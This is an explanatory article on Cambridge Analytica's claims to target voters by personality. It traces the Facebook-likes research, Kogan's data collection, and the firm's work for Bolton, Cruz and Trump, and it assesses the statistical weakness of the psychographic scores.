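# Cambridge Analytica's claims to target voters by personality

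## From Facebook likes to personality scores, 2007 to 2015

Cambridge Analytica was a political consulting firm that worked in the United States from 2014 to 2018. It said it could predict the personality of every American adult and tailor political messages to the result. The trade term for this is psychographics, which means sorting people by personality, values or attitudes instead of by age, sex, income or place. The firm grew out of SCL, a British company that Nigel Oakes, a former advertising man, started in the 1990s to run influence campaigns for businesses, politicians and later defence ministries. According to the magazine Mother Jones, Alexander Nix, a former financial analyst whose job was to expand SCL's non-military business, pitched an American venture in 2013 to the hedge fund billionaire Robert Mercer and his daughter Rebekah, both large donors to Republican causes. They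 agreed to invest a reported $15 million. The new company dates from 31 December 2013, and Nix became its chief executive.

Cambridge Analytica may not have been able to measure voters' personalities. Even if it could, campaigns may not have used the measurements, or the messages may not have changed anyone's vote. The measuring began as academic psychology, several years before SCL took an interest.

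### The Big Five

Psychologists usually describe personality with five traits, known as the Big Five or OCEAN, after their initials. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) defines them. Open people are imaginative, curious and drawn to the new and unusual. Conscientious people plan, organise and keep at long-term goals, while people low on the trait are spontaneous and easy-going. Extraverts seek company and stimulation. Agreeable people trust others and cooperate, while disagreeable people compete and are slower to compromise. Neuroticism is a tendency to mood swings, anxiety, guilt and anger, and its opposite is called emotional stability. Each trait is a scale rather than a type, and most people score near the middle.

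A questionnaire measures the traits by having people rate statements about themselves. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* describes a version with 20 to 100 statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The ratings for all the statements about one trait add up to a score on that trait. An extraversion score of 14 means little until one compares it with other people's scores and finds that it is higher than, say, two-thirds of them.

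The questionnaire itself is noisy. Psychologists measure this by giving people the same test twice and correlating the results. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores move together, on a scale from -1 to 1. Its square is the share of variation in one set that the other explains. Matthew Hindman, who studies how digital firms build audiences, reported in The Conversation's *How Cambridge Analytica’s Facebook targeting model really worked* (2018) that people's Big Five scores correlate with their retake scores at about 0.7 to 0.8. Short tests are less reliable.

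### Predicting traits from likes

In 2007 David Stillwell, then a doctoral student in psychology, put a Big Five questionnaire on Facebook as an app called myPersonality. Millions of people took it, and Mother Jones reports that about 4 million let Stillwell keep their results and data on their Facebook habits. Psychologists had previously struggled to get personality data on anything like that scale.

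The 2013 study used the part of this collection that covered 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their likes, the public marks of approval that Facebook users give to pages for bands, brands, films or slogans. For 54,373 of them, the researchers also had scores from a 20-item questionnaire. They put the likes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each page, entering a 1 where the person had liked the page and a 0 where they had not. Users had liked more than 9 million different pages, most of them liked by only one or two people. Kosinski and colleagues dropped every page with fewer than 20 likes, which left 55,814 pages and roughly 10 million likes.

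The table was so wide and empty that it was awkward to work with, so Kosinski and colleagues compressed it using singular-value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra. The technique finds sets of pages that tend to attract the same people and replaces the original columns with far fewer new ones, called components. Hindman compares this with a well-known method for predicting film ratings on Netflix, where one component might run from action films to slow films. Kosinski's team kept 100 components, which together captured 28% of the variation in the table, so each person was now represented by 100 numbers instead of a list of likes.

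The last step was a regression. For each trait, the researchers fitted an equation that multiplies each of the 100 components by a weight and adds the results to a constant. They chose the weights that brought the predictions as close as possible to the questionnaire scores. An equation with that many weights can fit the quirks of its own data, so they split the volunteers into ten groups, fitted the weights on nine, predicted the scores of the tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every group. Once fitted, the equations could estimate anyone's personality scores from their likes, even if they had never taken a test, which is what SCL would want.

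Some of the links are easy to believe. People who liked Oscar Wilde, Plato or Leonard Cohen on Facebook tended to score high on openness, while those who liked NASCAR or a page called "I don't read" tended to score low. Liking beer pong was associated with extraversion, and liking Minecraft with introversion.

Predicted and measured scores correlated at 0.43 for openness and 0.40 for extraversion. For conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism the correlation was 0.29 or 0.30, going by the range that *Toward Psychoinformatics*, a paper on computing methods in psychology, reports for the study. Squaring these correlations shows that the predictions accounted for 18% of the variation between people in openness, 16% in extraversion and about 9% in each of the other three traits. Kosinski and colleagues pointed out that 0.43 is close to 0.50, the correlation between people's openness scores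 when they took the questionnaire twice, and concluded that likes were roughly as informative as the test. This is true of that test, but a 20-item questionnaire has only about four statements per trait, and 0.50 is a low reliability. For the other traits, the predictions reached about half the questionnaire's reliability.

The model predicted other traits from the same likes far more accurately. Given one Democrat and one Republican, it could tell which was which 85% of the time, and given one man and one woman, 93% of the time. The volunteers were 62% female and under 26 years old on average, so even the modest personality figures come from people who did not resemble the American electorate.

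A second study, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015) by Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, attracted more attention. It used 86,220 volunteers and a longer questionnaire of 100 items. Predictions from likes correlated with people's own answers at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for their Facebook friends' judgments. According to the University of Cambridge's press release, *Facebook's Infection*, the computer needed 10 likes to judge someone more accurately than a work colleague did, 70 to outperform a friend or roommate, 150 for a parent or sibling and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227.

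The ladder shows that the people around us are poor at guessing, on a ten-item form, how we would fill in a questionnaire, as much as it shows that the computer is good. A correlation of 0.56 explains only 31% of the variation. Part of the gain over 2013 probably came from the longer test, because its scores are less noisy and so easier to predict.

According to Hindman, Facebook made likes private by default within weeks of the first of the two studies. Accuracy did not improve much in later work. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, published in March 2024, cites a meta-analysis of predictions from social media data in which the correlations range from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion.

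### What GSR built for SCL

Christopher Wylie, a young Canadian technologist working for SCL, was very interested in the 2013 paper. His link to its authors was Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge who had his own Facebook app for research. Wylie first wanted to buy the myPersonality data. Kogan (2018) told a committee of the British Parliament, in *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan*, that Stillwell considered this for a few months and refused because he had told his users that the data were for academic purposes. Stillwell and Kosinski then proposed, together with Kogan, to make the predictions on new data. They asked for $500,000, which SCL thought unreasonable for models with no commercial record, and Kogan ended up doing both the collecting and the modelling.

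To do so, Kogan and a colleague registered a company, Global Science Research (GSR). *Opinion of the Commission* (2019), written by Commissioner Phillips for the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, gives the fullest account of GSR's contract with SCL Elections, signed on 4 June 2014. GSR was to collect Facebook data on people in 11 states, generate personality scores for them, match them to voter records that SCL supplied, and send the matched records back with the scores attached. SCL acted on behalf of Cambridge Analytica, and Nix signed the contract.

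Kogan's method relied on a Facebook feature that let an app collect data on its users and also on their friends, who had never used it. Facebook had announced in April 2014 that it would end this, but it gave existing apps another year. Kogan's app already existed, so it qualified for the extra year and needed only a new name and new terms.

During the summer the survey company Qualtrics recruited between 200,000 and 300,000 Americans and paid them three or four dollars each to answer questions and log in to the app. Kogan put SCL's bill at about $800,000, and Phillips put it at "over $500,000". The surveys went out in four waves and asked about personality, political orientation, how often people voted and their views on controversial issues. The quiz called "thisisyourdigitallife" was a later version of the app. Only a few hundred people used it, and Kogan said that none of its data went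 to SCL. If he is right, the popular story that SCL got its data from Americans taking a fun personality quiz is wrong.

The paid survey takers had the same role as the myPersonality volunteers in 2013. Their answers and likes were used to train the model, which then scored their friends, for whom GSR had likes but no answers. According to Phillips, Kogan attached a confidence level to each score and generally wanted at least 10 likes before trusting it. A small trial showed that the Facebook profiles could be matched to voter files, which a campaign would need to make much use of the scores.

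Kogan's method differed from the published one. In an email to Hindman, he called it "a multi-step co-occurrence approach" and said that singular-value decomposition can work poorly when some users have many more likes than others. He also confirmed that the two methods were fundamentally similar, since both reduce a large number of likes to a few dimensions.

GSR delivered the scores for the 11 states in late 2014. SCL then asked for the other 39 states, and under a second agreement, made in January 2015, it paid GSR £230,000 for a more limited set of personality predictions. Kogan (2018) told a US Senate subcommittee, in *Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan*, that about 30 million personality profiles went to SCL in all. That is no more than about an eighth of American adults. The firm would have had to estimate everyone else's personality from something other than likes.

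Accounts differ on what else SCL received. Kogan said it got names, birth dates, locations and gender where available, the personality scores and a few other predictions, and some information on who was friends with whom. In 2015, he said, it also got data on whether each person had liked any of about 500 pages that SCL had picked, which amounted to about 4% of the likes. He said GSR never gave SCL the full set, but did give one to Eunoia, Wylie's company, and later told Eunoia to destroy it. Phillips writes that in April 2015 GSR also agreed to hand over the Facebook data used to train the algorithm. This matters because a firm with the training data could rebuild the model and try to improve it, rather than having to accept the scores as given. Both accounts are open to doubt, because Kogan was defending himself and the commission took its facts from a complaint that Cambridge Analytica,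 by then bankrupt, never answered.

### How good the scores were

Kogan told Parliament that the scores were "highly inaccurate". He estimated that GSR got all five traits right for about 1% of people and all five wrong for about 6%. He said the scores were more accurate than random guesses but less accurate than assuming that everyone is average on every trait. In an email to colleagues on 18 March 2018, reproduced in The Outline's *Read the full Kogan email*, he gave the correlation between predicted and actual scores as around 0.3 for all five traits.

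The email shows how a prediction can beat chance and still be worse than no prediction at all. Left unadjusted, a model with a correlation of 0.3 places nearly everyone close to the middle, because "when in doubt, the average is the most sensible prediction". A list of 30 million people who are all roughly average looks like a poor product, so GSR spread the scores out until they looked like real personalities.

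The cost of doing this can be worked out with a line of algebra. What follows is an illustration and not Kogan's own calculation. Measure a trait so that the average person scores 0 and the variance is 1, and judge a set of predictions by its mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and true scores. Calling everyone average gives an error of 1, which is just the variance. If the predictions vary as much as the true scores do, the error is

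1 + 1 - 2r = 2(1 - r).

Random guesses with a realistic spread have r = 0 and an error of 2. At r = 0.3 the error is 1.4, which is better than random guessing but worse than the error of 1 from predicting the average for everyone, so both of Kogan's comparisons hold. Predictions with a realistic spread beat the average only when r is above 0.5.

Multiplying every prediction by r corrects this by shrinking it towards the average. The error then falls to 1 - r², or 0.91 at r = 0.3, which is a little better than predicting the average for everyone.

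| Correlation | Error, predictions spread out | Error, predictions shrunk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random guessing) | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 (Kogan's figure for GSR) | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.43 (openness, 2013 study) | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.56 (2015 study) | 0.88 | 0.69 |

Even the best trait in the 2013 study would have lost to the average if someone had stretched the scores in this way.

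Kogan's figures of 1% and 6% also look worse than they are. His evidence does not define "right", but suppose it means placing a person in the correct third of the population (low, middle or high) on a trait. If scores follow a bell curve and the traits are independent, a prediction at r = 0.3 is right about 42% of the time, against 33% by chance. All five predictions are then right for 1.3% of people and all five wrong for 6.5%, very near what Kogan reported. Guessing would give 0.4% and 13%. His percentages and his correlation therefore appear to reflect the same weak but real signal, and the 1% is small mostly because all five predictions must be right for the same person.

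Squared error may also not be the right measure for a campaign. Microtargeting means using data about individuals or small groups to choose which message each receives, so a campaign mainly needs to know how people rank. Stretching the scores doesn't change the ranking. On the same assumptions, a campaign that sent a fear-based message to the third of people with the highest neuroticism scores would reach a group that was, on average, about a third of a standard deviation more neurotic than the public. About 46% of the group would actually be in the most neurotic third, and about 22% would be in the least neurotic third. This is crude, but scoring everyone as average would give the campaign no way to choose. Kogan's claim in the email that using the scores for microtargeting "could realistically only hurt" is therefore stronger than his own numbers support. He made a better argument in his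 evidence to Parliament and the Senate, where he said that Facebook's ordinary advertising tools already offered a more effective way to reach people by personality.

Hindman also questions what the scores measured. A model of this kind picks up every pattern in the likes, which reflect age, sex, education and party much more strongly than personality. A list of people low in openness and high in neuroticism might serve equally well as a list of older, less educated Republican men. If so, a campaign could have found the scores useful without learning much about anyone's personality, and could have got much of the same information from a voter file.

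Kogan had good reason to play down the scores' accuracy. By the spring of 2018 he was accused of supplying the data for mass manipulation, and a product that did not work made for a good defence. Hindman acknowledges this incentive, and that nobody outside could verify the figure, yet finds it "a bit low, but plausible". It is at the bottom of the range that Kosinski and colleagues had published, about where one would expect a hurried commercial version to be. Cambridge Analytica was in the same trouble and also played down the scores. After Kogan appeared before Parliament in April 2018, MIT Technology Review reported, the company described its results as "just above random guessing in statistical terms". Three years earlier, according to Phillips, Nix and SCL had told Kogan that their clients' feedback was very positive and that they would like to do more projects with GSR.

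## The sales pitch and the campaigns that tried it, 2014 to September 2016

The clients whose praise Nix passed on to Kogan were presumably from the 2014 midterm elections. According to Mother Jones, Cambridge Analytica had eight clients in federal politics in 2013 and 2014, and members of the Mercer family had given money to all of them. "It was the Mercers that made people work with us," an early employee told the magazine. The client list is therefore poor evidence that campaigns believed in personality scores, and how they used the scores is more informative.

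### The Bolton advertisements

The clearest case is a super PAC run by John Bolton, a former ambassador to the United Nations who later became Donald Trump's national security adviser. A super PAC may spend unlimited money supporting or opposing candidates but may not donate to them. The Bolton group's director, Sarah Tinsley, swore in *Declaration of Sarah Tinsley* (2019) that Bolton became interested in data analytics after reading *The Victory Lab*, the journalist Sasha Issenberg's book on campaign science, and that a donor then recommended SCL. The super PAC signed up in July 2014 and paid Cambridge Analytica $341,025 in that election cycle. CNN (2018) noted that Robert Mercer gave the super PAC $1 million over the same period.

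The contract was for "behavioral microtargeting with psychographic messaging", according to WRAL's *Bolton Was Early Beneficiary of Cambridge Analytica’s Facebook Data*, a republished New York Times article. The aims were to win Senate seats for Republicans in New Hampshire, Arkansas and North Carolina, get voters thinking about national security and make Bolton better known, according to a memo cited in CREW and Democracy 21's *Request for Investigation of SCL Elections Ltd., Cambridge Analytica LLC, Alexander Nix* (2018).

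The work produced six 30-second spots that aired on satellite television, which can show different advertisements to different households. Issenberg, who wrote about the firm for Bloomberg in November 2015, described a cheerful spot for voters the model had scored as conscientious and agreeable. It had upbeat music and showed Bolton outdoors on a bright day, talking about leaving a stronger, safer America to the nation's children. The spot for neurotic voters was frightening and contrasted scenes of violent chaos with a picture of a small boy waving an American flag.

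In January 2020 Quartz published five of the ads, all supporting Thom Tillis in North Carolina, from documents that a former employee had leaked. The ad for people high in openness featured refugees from Iraq and Syria and a plea to protect allies. Extraverts got an ad about leadership, and agreeable people heard that Bolton had worked with both parties. The match between message and trait is loose in places. The super PAC could probably have swapped the ads for agreeable and conscientious viewers without anyone noticing, because both promise a safer or stronger country for the children.

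The firm measured an effect, though only roughly. Among voters it had classed as neurotic and shown the frightening ad, 34% named national security as their most important issue, compared with 22% of a more general control group. Conscientious voters showed a similar increase, and the leaked documents contain no results for the other three traits.

This comparison cannot show that matching the message to the personality worked. Neurotic people worry more, so they may have been more likely to put national security first even before they saw the frightening spot. Even if that spot caused the whole difference, the cheerful one might have done just as well with the same people. To find out, the firm would have had to show the frightening spot to a random half of the people with high neuroticism scores and the cheerful spot to the other half, then do the same with people whose scores were low.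 People who named national security to a pollster also would not necessarily vote for Tillis.

The firm made a bigger claim in its sales documents. According to the British broadcaster Channel 4, they describe online advertisements from 2014 "tailored to voter personality profiles" and an average rise of 8% in turnout among people who seldom voted. People chosen because they rarely voted tend to turn out at closer to the average rate in the next election whatever they are sent, so without a comparison group the rise is little evidence that the advertisements worked.

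Accounts conflict over how much the firm shaped the Bolton ads. The *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2021) from the FEC, which enforces American campaign finance law, quotes the firm's own report on the 2014 elections. The firm boasted in that report that Bolton's media teams "took direction well" and worked with Harris MacLeod of SCL to fit each message to its target. Tinsley, however, swore that other vendors had already written the messages, that the firm only supplied "personality cluster data" and kept missing its deadlines, and that MacLeod was a support specialist nobody had asked for.

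Both sides had motives for what they said. The firm was advertising itself, and the super PAC was answering complaints that foreigners had taken part in its decisions, which American law forbids. But in 2017, before the complaints, Bolton had boasted about the committee's "advanced psychographic data", according to The New Republic's *John Bolton is now part of the Cambridge Analytica scandal*. The FEC closed the case without settling the facts. Its lawyers could not obtain the firm's records from Britain and never heard from Wylie, as the FEC's *Second General Counsel's Report* explains. But even by Tinsley's account, the super PAC did use the personality data, since the consultants relied on it to judge how different types of people would receive their messages.

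It is less certain which measurements the super PAC used. Wylie said its data and modelling came from the Facebook profiles, but GSR finished delivering its scores only in late 2014, and the election was on 4 November.

Mark Groombridge, a longtime Bolton adviser who worked on the super PAC, told the Center for Public Integrity in 2018 that the data were "comically bad" and that he had known by August 2014 that they lacked value. Like Kogan, he was speaking after the scandal broke, but he also had an email he wrote to Tinsley in November 2014 saying the data had "serious credibility problems". The super PAC kept paying the firm and had spent more than $1.1 million with it by 2016. Groombridge attributed the continued payments to the $5 million that Mercer gave the committee between 2014 and 2017. Of the candidates the super PAC backed in 2014, Tillis and Tom Cotton of Arkansas won and Scott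 Brown of New Hampshire lost, but these results don't show whether the advertisements helped.

### One reporter's scores

For his Bloomberg article, Issenberg also compared the firm's profile of him with his results on a 100-item personality questionnaire. The scores are percentiles, so a 70 means he ranked above 70% of people on the trait.

| Trait | Firm's prediction | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
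| Neuroticism | 70th | 16th |
| Conscientiousness | 11th | 76th |
| Openness | top half percent | 60th |

Cambridge Analytica was roughly right about Issenberg's extraversion and agreeableness. Its estimates of the other three traits were far off, and two of them were on the wrong side of the average. If he had been a voter on Bolton's list, he would have been a natural target for the frightening ad, even though he was calm and conscientious by his own answers.

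One person's scores can't establish how accurate a model is. Assuming the bell curves and stretched-out predictions of the earlier illustration and Kogan's correlation of 0.3, a model would miss by at least as much as it did for Issenberg on neuroticism for about 20% of people, on conscientiousness for about 10%, and on openness for about 5%. If the firm had been guessing at random, the figures would be about 28%, 17% and 10%. Issenberg's profile is therefore about what one might get from either a weak model or a worthless one.

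A good model would be less likely to miss the reporter's openness score by so much. At the correlation of 0.56 that Youyou and colleagues reported in 2015, only about one person in 75 would see an error that large. This comparison still calls for some caution, because an accurate profile would have made less of a story for the reporter.

The firm was much better placed than Issenberg to settle the matter. It said it had questionnaire answers from hundreds of thousands of Americans. It could have left some of them out when building the model, used the model to predict them, and published the correlation between the predicted and actual answers.

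### The Cruz campaign

By then the firm's most important client was Ted Cruz, a senator from Texas who was seeking the Republican presidential nomination. The Mercers had brought the two together. Leswing (2015), in *Ted Cruz’s Secret Weapon*, found from that year's filings that Cruz had paid the firm $750,000 and a rival candidate, Ben Carson, had paid it $220,000. Davies (2016) reported in the Guardian that Cruz's payments had passed $3 million by the day of the Iowa caucuses, the party meetings that open the primary season. The firm placed 12 employees at Cruz's headquarters in Houston and took charge of the campaign's data and digital work.

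Nix told Detrow (2016), a reporter for the American broadcaster NPR, that the firm had given a 120-question personality survey to "hundreds and hundreds of thousands of people". It then combined the results with polls, voter records and online activity to build a model that could score everyone else. Nix said he could quantify a stranger's personality once he had "talked to enough people who look like you", meaning people with similar data. The model allowed the firm to offer scores for the large majority of adults, whose likes GSR had never collected.

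For the campaign, the firm used the scores to sort voters into types. Mother Jones obtained internal memos that describe four kinds of possible Cruz voter, called timid traditionalists, stoic traditionalists, temperamental people and relaxed leaders. NHPR's *What Did Cambridge Analytica Do During The 2016 Election?* reports six profiles, so the memos may have covered only some of them. Sorting people into a few types loses some of the information that a scale measures.

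In the memos, the firm suggested presenting Cruz's plan to abolish the tax agency, the IRS, differently to different personality types. It described timid traditionalists as "highly emotional" but said they valued order and structure, so the campaign was to present the plan to them as a way to restore order to the system. The firm suggested a picture of a family enjoying a moment together, with a smaller image of Washington off to one side. For temperamental people, it suggested showing a young man throwing away his tax return and taking the key of his motorbike to go for a ride.

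The campaign used these models in calls, emails and flyers in Iowa. Much of its other targeting did not use personality. For example, when a Republican Jewish group met at a Las Vegas hotel in May 2015, the campaign ran web advertisements about Cruz's devotion to Israel that only people inside the hotel complex could see, according to The Texas Tribune (2015). Anyone who credited Cruz's data operation with a victory would still have to show which part of it was responsible.

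Cruz won Iowa on 1 February 2016, and Nix took credit on Fox News, but the polls don't support his claim. Cruz was already polling at 28% in the state when the firm began using the personality techniques on 1 December 2015, and he moved between 23% and 32% from then until the caucuses. The messages may still have helped, since Cruz might have lost ground without them. But the campaign had no comparison group of voters who received the ordinary message, so it could not tell whether the techniques worked.

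Cruz's staff had other reasons to lose faith in the firm. It had promised them Ripon, a single program for managing the voter database, targeting, door-to-door canvassing, fundraising and surveys. For months Chris Wilson, who ran the campaign's data and digital team, asked about it and was told it was almost ready. Former staffers told Mother Jones that in August 2015 one of the firm's consultants informed Wilson that Ripon did not exist and never would. They came to believe that the campaign had been paying to develop a product it thought it had bought. Cruz's biggest donors owned the firm, so he could not easily dismiss it. Instead, the campaign cut the firm's staff in Houston from 12 to 3.

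The firm also refused to show the campaign how it had arrived at the personality types, so Cruz's analysts, who were capable of checking the models, could not do so. Two weeks before the South Carolina primary, they discovered that the firm had not updated the voter database behind its models for seven months. Because of this record-keeping failure, the campaign was missing 70,000 people it should have been targeting.

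Cruz came third in South Carolina. His campaign stopped using the personality models after that primary, according to NHPR, or days later, after the first four states had voted, according to Mother Jones. The most extensive trial of the method in a presidential race had lasted less than three months, and Cruz's campaign ended it while he was still a serious contender.

### The Concordia talk

On 19 September 2016 Nix presented this work as a triumph at the Concordia Annual Summit, a conference in New York, in a session titled "The Power of Big Data and Psychographics". Concordia's co-founder, Matthew Swift, later explained in *The Challenge of our Time* that the organisers had invited Nix because he was one of the few people to predict Cruz's victory in Iowa, and that they wanted to know exactly what the firm had done. prog.world's *The most successful and most scandalous Data Science project*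 is a back-translated transcript that preserves the order of the talk but is unreliable for Nix's wording.

Nix began with Cruz, an unpopular senator whom few voters had heard of and who became, in Nix's words, "the only credible threat to the phenomenon Donald Trump". He credited three methods, starting with behavioural science. To explain it, he asked the audience to imagine trying to keep strangers off a private beach. A sign warning of sharks would work better than one saying the beach was private, because it appeals to a deeper motive. This is a reasonable example of persuasion by fear, but an odd way to introduce personality targeting, since everyone who walks past sees the same sign.

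Nix then mocked campaigns that send all women or all African Americans the same message, and argued that personality drives behaviour and therefore votes. He said the firm had surveyed hundreds of thousands of Americans on the OCEAN traits and could now predict the personality of every adult in the country. A model can produce a score for every adult whether or not the scores are accurate, and Nix gave no figure for their accuracy. His claim was also in some tension with his mockery of demographic targeting, because the firm inferred the personality of people who had not taken the survey partly from demographic facts such as age, sex and ethnicity.

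His best-known example was a pair of messages on gun rights. Voters high in neuroticism and conscientiousness would see the threat of a burglary, with a gun as the insurance policy. Voters who were agreeable and low in openness would see shooting as a family tradition, passed from grandfather to father to son. In 2015 the firm had tied the gun example to different traits. It may have revised its view in the meantime, but the change makes the pairings look more like illustrations for a sales talk than results from tests on voters.

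The second method was data analytics. Nix repeated the claim, which investigators later examined, that the firm held 4,000 or 5,000 data points on every adult American. He then showed a chart that plotted Iowa voters by party leaning, from Democrats to committed Republicans, and by how likely they were to attend the caucuses. He picked out about 45,000 people who would certainly turn out but needed some persuading to support Cruz. On the whole they were low in neuroticism, fairly low in openness and slightly conscientious. He narrowed the group to those who cared about gun rights and concluded that they needed a gun message suited to their personality.

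Neither of Nix's two gun messages fully fits this group. The burglary message was meant for neurotic people, and this group scored low on neuroticism. The family tradition message suits their low openness, but it was also meant for agreeable people, and Nix did not mention agreeableness here. The personality scores may also have added little to the chart. Conservatives tend to score lower on openness than liberals, so likely Republican caucus-goers would probably score fairly low even if the model used only their party. Hindman's objection applies here too, and the chart's horizontal axis already showed party.

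Nix narrowed the group down to one man and showed a slide with the man's name and the coordinates of his home. He was a registered Republican, born in 1963, and "very low in neuroticism, quite low in openness, and slightly conscientious". Mother Jones looked him up and found that he lived in North Carolina, about a thousand miles from Iowa, so he could not have helped Cruz in the caucuses. The firm may have picked a convenient record to show what its system could display, which would make the slide a mock-up. The slide was the talk's only example of the method applied to a real person.

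The third method was addressable advertising, which delivers different advertisements to different people or households. Nix described matching offline records to browser cookies, sending a husband and wife different letters on the same issue, and using data from television set-top boxes to choose programmes that the target audience watched. Advertisers could do much of this, as Bolton's satellite spots had already shown. But the technology works equally well with a list sorted by age or gun ownership, so any help it gave Cruz did not depend on whether the personality scores were any good.

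As evidence of results, Nix said that Cruz had risen slowly and steadily from under 5% to over 35%. The low starting point may be fair if one counts from March 2015, when the campaign began and the firm was already working on the website and the data. But it cannot be used to show that psychographics worked in Iowa, where Cruz had reached 28% before the personality work began. Former Cruz staffers scoffed at the video of the talk. One senior staffer told Mother Jones that most of what Nix described was either untrue or something the campaign had designed itself.

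Nix ended by saying that two candidates remained in the presidential election and that "one of them is using these technologies". He meant Trump, who had hired the firm that summer. He did not specify which of the three technologies he was referring to, or mention that Cruz had stopped using the personality models almost seven months earlier.

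## What was used for Trump, and what investigators found, 2016 to 2020

After Trump won on 8 November 2016, Cambridge Analytica called its part in the victory "integral" and "pivotal" in press releases. Mother Jones quotes Nix telling an undercover Channel 4 reporter, whom he took for a client, that the firm did "all the research, all the data, all the analytics, all the targeting" and ran the digital and television campaigns. Another executive credited "the data and the research" for Trump winning the Electoral College despite losing the popular vote by three million.

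These boasts leave out personality, and the firm backed away from its personality claims when journalists asked about them. In March 2017 the New York Times examined the personality profiles, which Nix called the "secret sauce". According to The Democratic Strategist, a political blog, a dozen Republican consultants and former Trump aides, along with current and former employees, told the paper that the firm exaggerated what it could do with the profiles. Fortune's *Cambridge Analytica Wasn't Quite What It Claimed to Be* (2018) reported that the firm's executives had admitted to the Times that the Trump campaign did not use psychographics at all. BuzzFeed News' *The Truth About The Trump Data Team That People Are Freaking Out* reached the same conclusion after 13 interviews with former employees, campaign staff and executives at other Republican consultancies.

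The admission is more believable because of its date. In March 2017 the firm was trying to use Trump's victory to win new business, and saying that its best-known product had played no part in that victory did not help.

### Nix's evidence to Parliament

Nix explained the omission on 27 February 2018 to the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, which was investigating fake news. According to the committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2018), he first said that the firm had talked to Trump's team about moving its Cruz technology across, to give Trump "the same or similar capability". When Damian Collins, the committee's chair, asked whether it had done so, Nix replied, "That is exactly what we did."

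Collins then asked whether Trump had received the three-part approach described in the Concordia talk, and Nix said no. The firm had joined about five and a half months before polling day and had to build an entire analytics operation. It chose to focus on data analytics, digital work and television, and had no time to add the personality work.

Collins objected that a profile of every voter in America is not specific to one candidate, so the firm could have reused it. Nix answered that the firm had to put the profiles into the context of a campaign, and that everything it had done with them for Cruz was about Cruz. Repeating that for Trump, he said, would have been "the most enormous piece of work". Collins still found it strange that the firm had left out what seemed to be its main selling point.

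Nix's answer is partly reasonable. A neuroticism score is the same whoever is running, but someone still has to work out what a neurotic voter might like about Trump, then write and test the advertisements. The shortage of time is harder to accept. Cruz's campaign had used the personality models for less than three months in all, although the firm had worked for it for longer. And in September 2015 Nix had emailed colleagues the terms of a proposed trial for Trump, lasting at least 60 days, in which the firm would cover the cost of "psychographics", modelling and creative work. Campaign Legal Center, a campaign finance watchdog, reproduces the email and many of the firm's other internal papers in its complaint, *Supplemental evidence for MUR 7147* (2020). The trial may have been a smaller job than a general election, but Nix evidently thought then that 60 days was enough for some personality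 work.

The Trump campaign may not have wanted psychographic targeting. Brad Parscale, who ran its digital operation, was asked about psychographics on the American programme 60 Minutes in 2017 and said, "I just don't think it works."

The committee also argued with Nix about Facebook likes. Rebecca Pow, one of its members, asked about the claim that a computer with enough of a person's likes knows them better than their spouse does. Nix said this was an academic's work, not the firm's. Paul Farrelly then read out a passage that attributed the claim to a speech Nix gave at a marketing conference in 2017. The passage included exact numbers of likes and the firm's name. "Those are not my words," Nix said, and he also denied having quoted the figures.

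The numbers come from Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell's 2015 study, so Nix was right about their source. But no one had shown that the firm's own model performed as well as the study's, and Kogan's figures for the scores he sold suggest it did not. The passage refers to the firm in the third person and reads more like a journalist's summary than a transcript, so it is unclear what Nix told the conference.

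Nix's testimony was wrong on one point. He said that GSR's research had been "fruitless", that GSR had supplied no data and that none of the firm's datasets drew on it. Investigators later found GSR's data in the firm's files. Nix's word alone is therefore weak evidence that Trump's campaign did not use personality scores. Documents written before the scandal are better evidence.

### The work for Trump

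Trump's campaign hired Cambridge Analytica in June 2016, after the Mercers had moved their support from Cruz to Trump. Paul Manafort, then the campaign's chairman, had not wanted the firm "anywhere near the campaign", according to a former Carson aide whom Manafort had asked about it. The firm sent three employees to San Antonio under Matt Oczkowski, its chief product officer, and the team grew to 13. They worked under Parscale, alongside his own staff, according to a Wired article excerpted in emptywheel's *Trump's Campaign Didn't Use Cambridge Analytica's Pyschographics; Did His SuperPAC?* (2017).

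Spending records show that the campaign paid the firm $5.9 million, starting on 29 July. Parscale said $5 million of this was for one large purchase of television advertising, which the firm bungled by running some of the ads in Washington, DC, where Trump had no hope of winning. If so, about $900,000 was left for everything else. Michael Glassner, the campaign's executive director, said it had relied mainly on data from the Republican National Committee (RNC), the party's governing body. Glassner said this in October 2017, just after news broke that Nix had approached Julian Assange of WikiLeaks about Hillary Clinton's emails, so the campaign had good reason to distance itself from the firm.

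The firm described its work in a 27-page debrief from February 2017. According to the debrief, the campaign had no central voter database and no statistical models when the team arrived, which supports what Nix said about the time available. The team settled into a weekly cycle. It polled voters for seven days, built models from the answers, and used the models to estimate each battleground-state voter's preference between Trump and Clinton, likelihood of voting and top issues. It then grouped voters by these estimates, bought advertisements aimed at each group, and started polling again.

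The debrief's list of what was modelled does not include personality. A sample plan for Georgia describes 444,371 persuadable voters by sex, ethnicity and the issues they cared about, such as the national debt and jobs.

The debrief also reports results, including 1.4 billion ad impressions and an average 3% rise in Trump's favourability. The firm withheld its turnout advertisements from some of Trump's supporters as a comparison group, and in a study of more than 100,000 voters it found that the advertisements had raised turnout by nearly 2%. The debrief does not explain how the firm chose this group, so this may not have been a proper experiment. But the firm clearly knew how to set up a comparison, and it had reported no evidence as strong for the personality messages it sold to Bolton and Cruz.

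In September 2020, Channel 4 reported that it had obtained the Trump campaign's database of almost 200 million Americans. The campaign had put voters into eight categories, one called "Deterrence". Channel 4 took this to mean people the campaign hoped would stay at home, and found that 3.5 million of them were Black.

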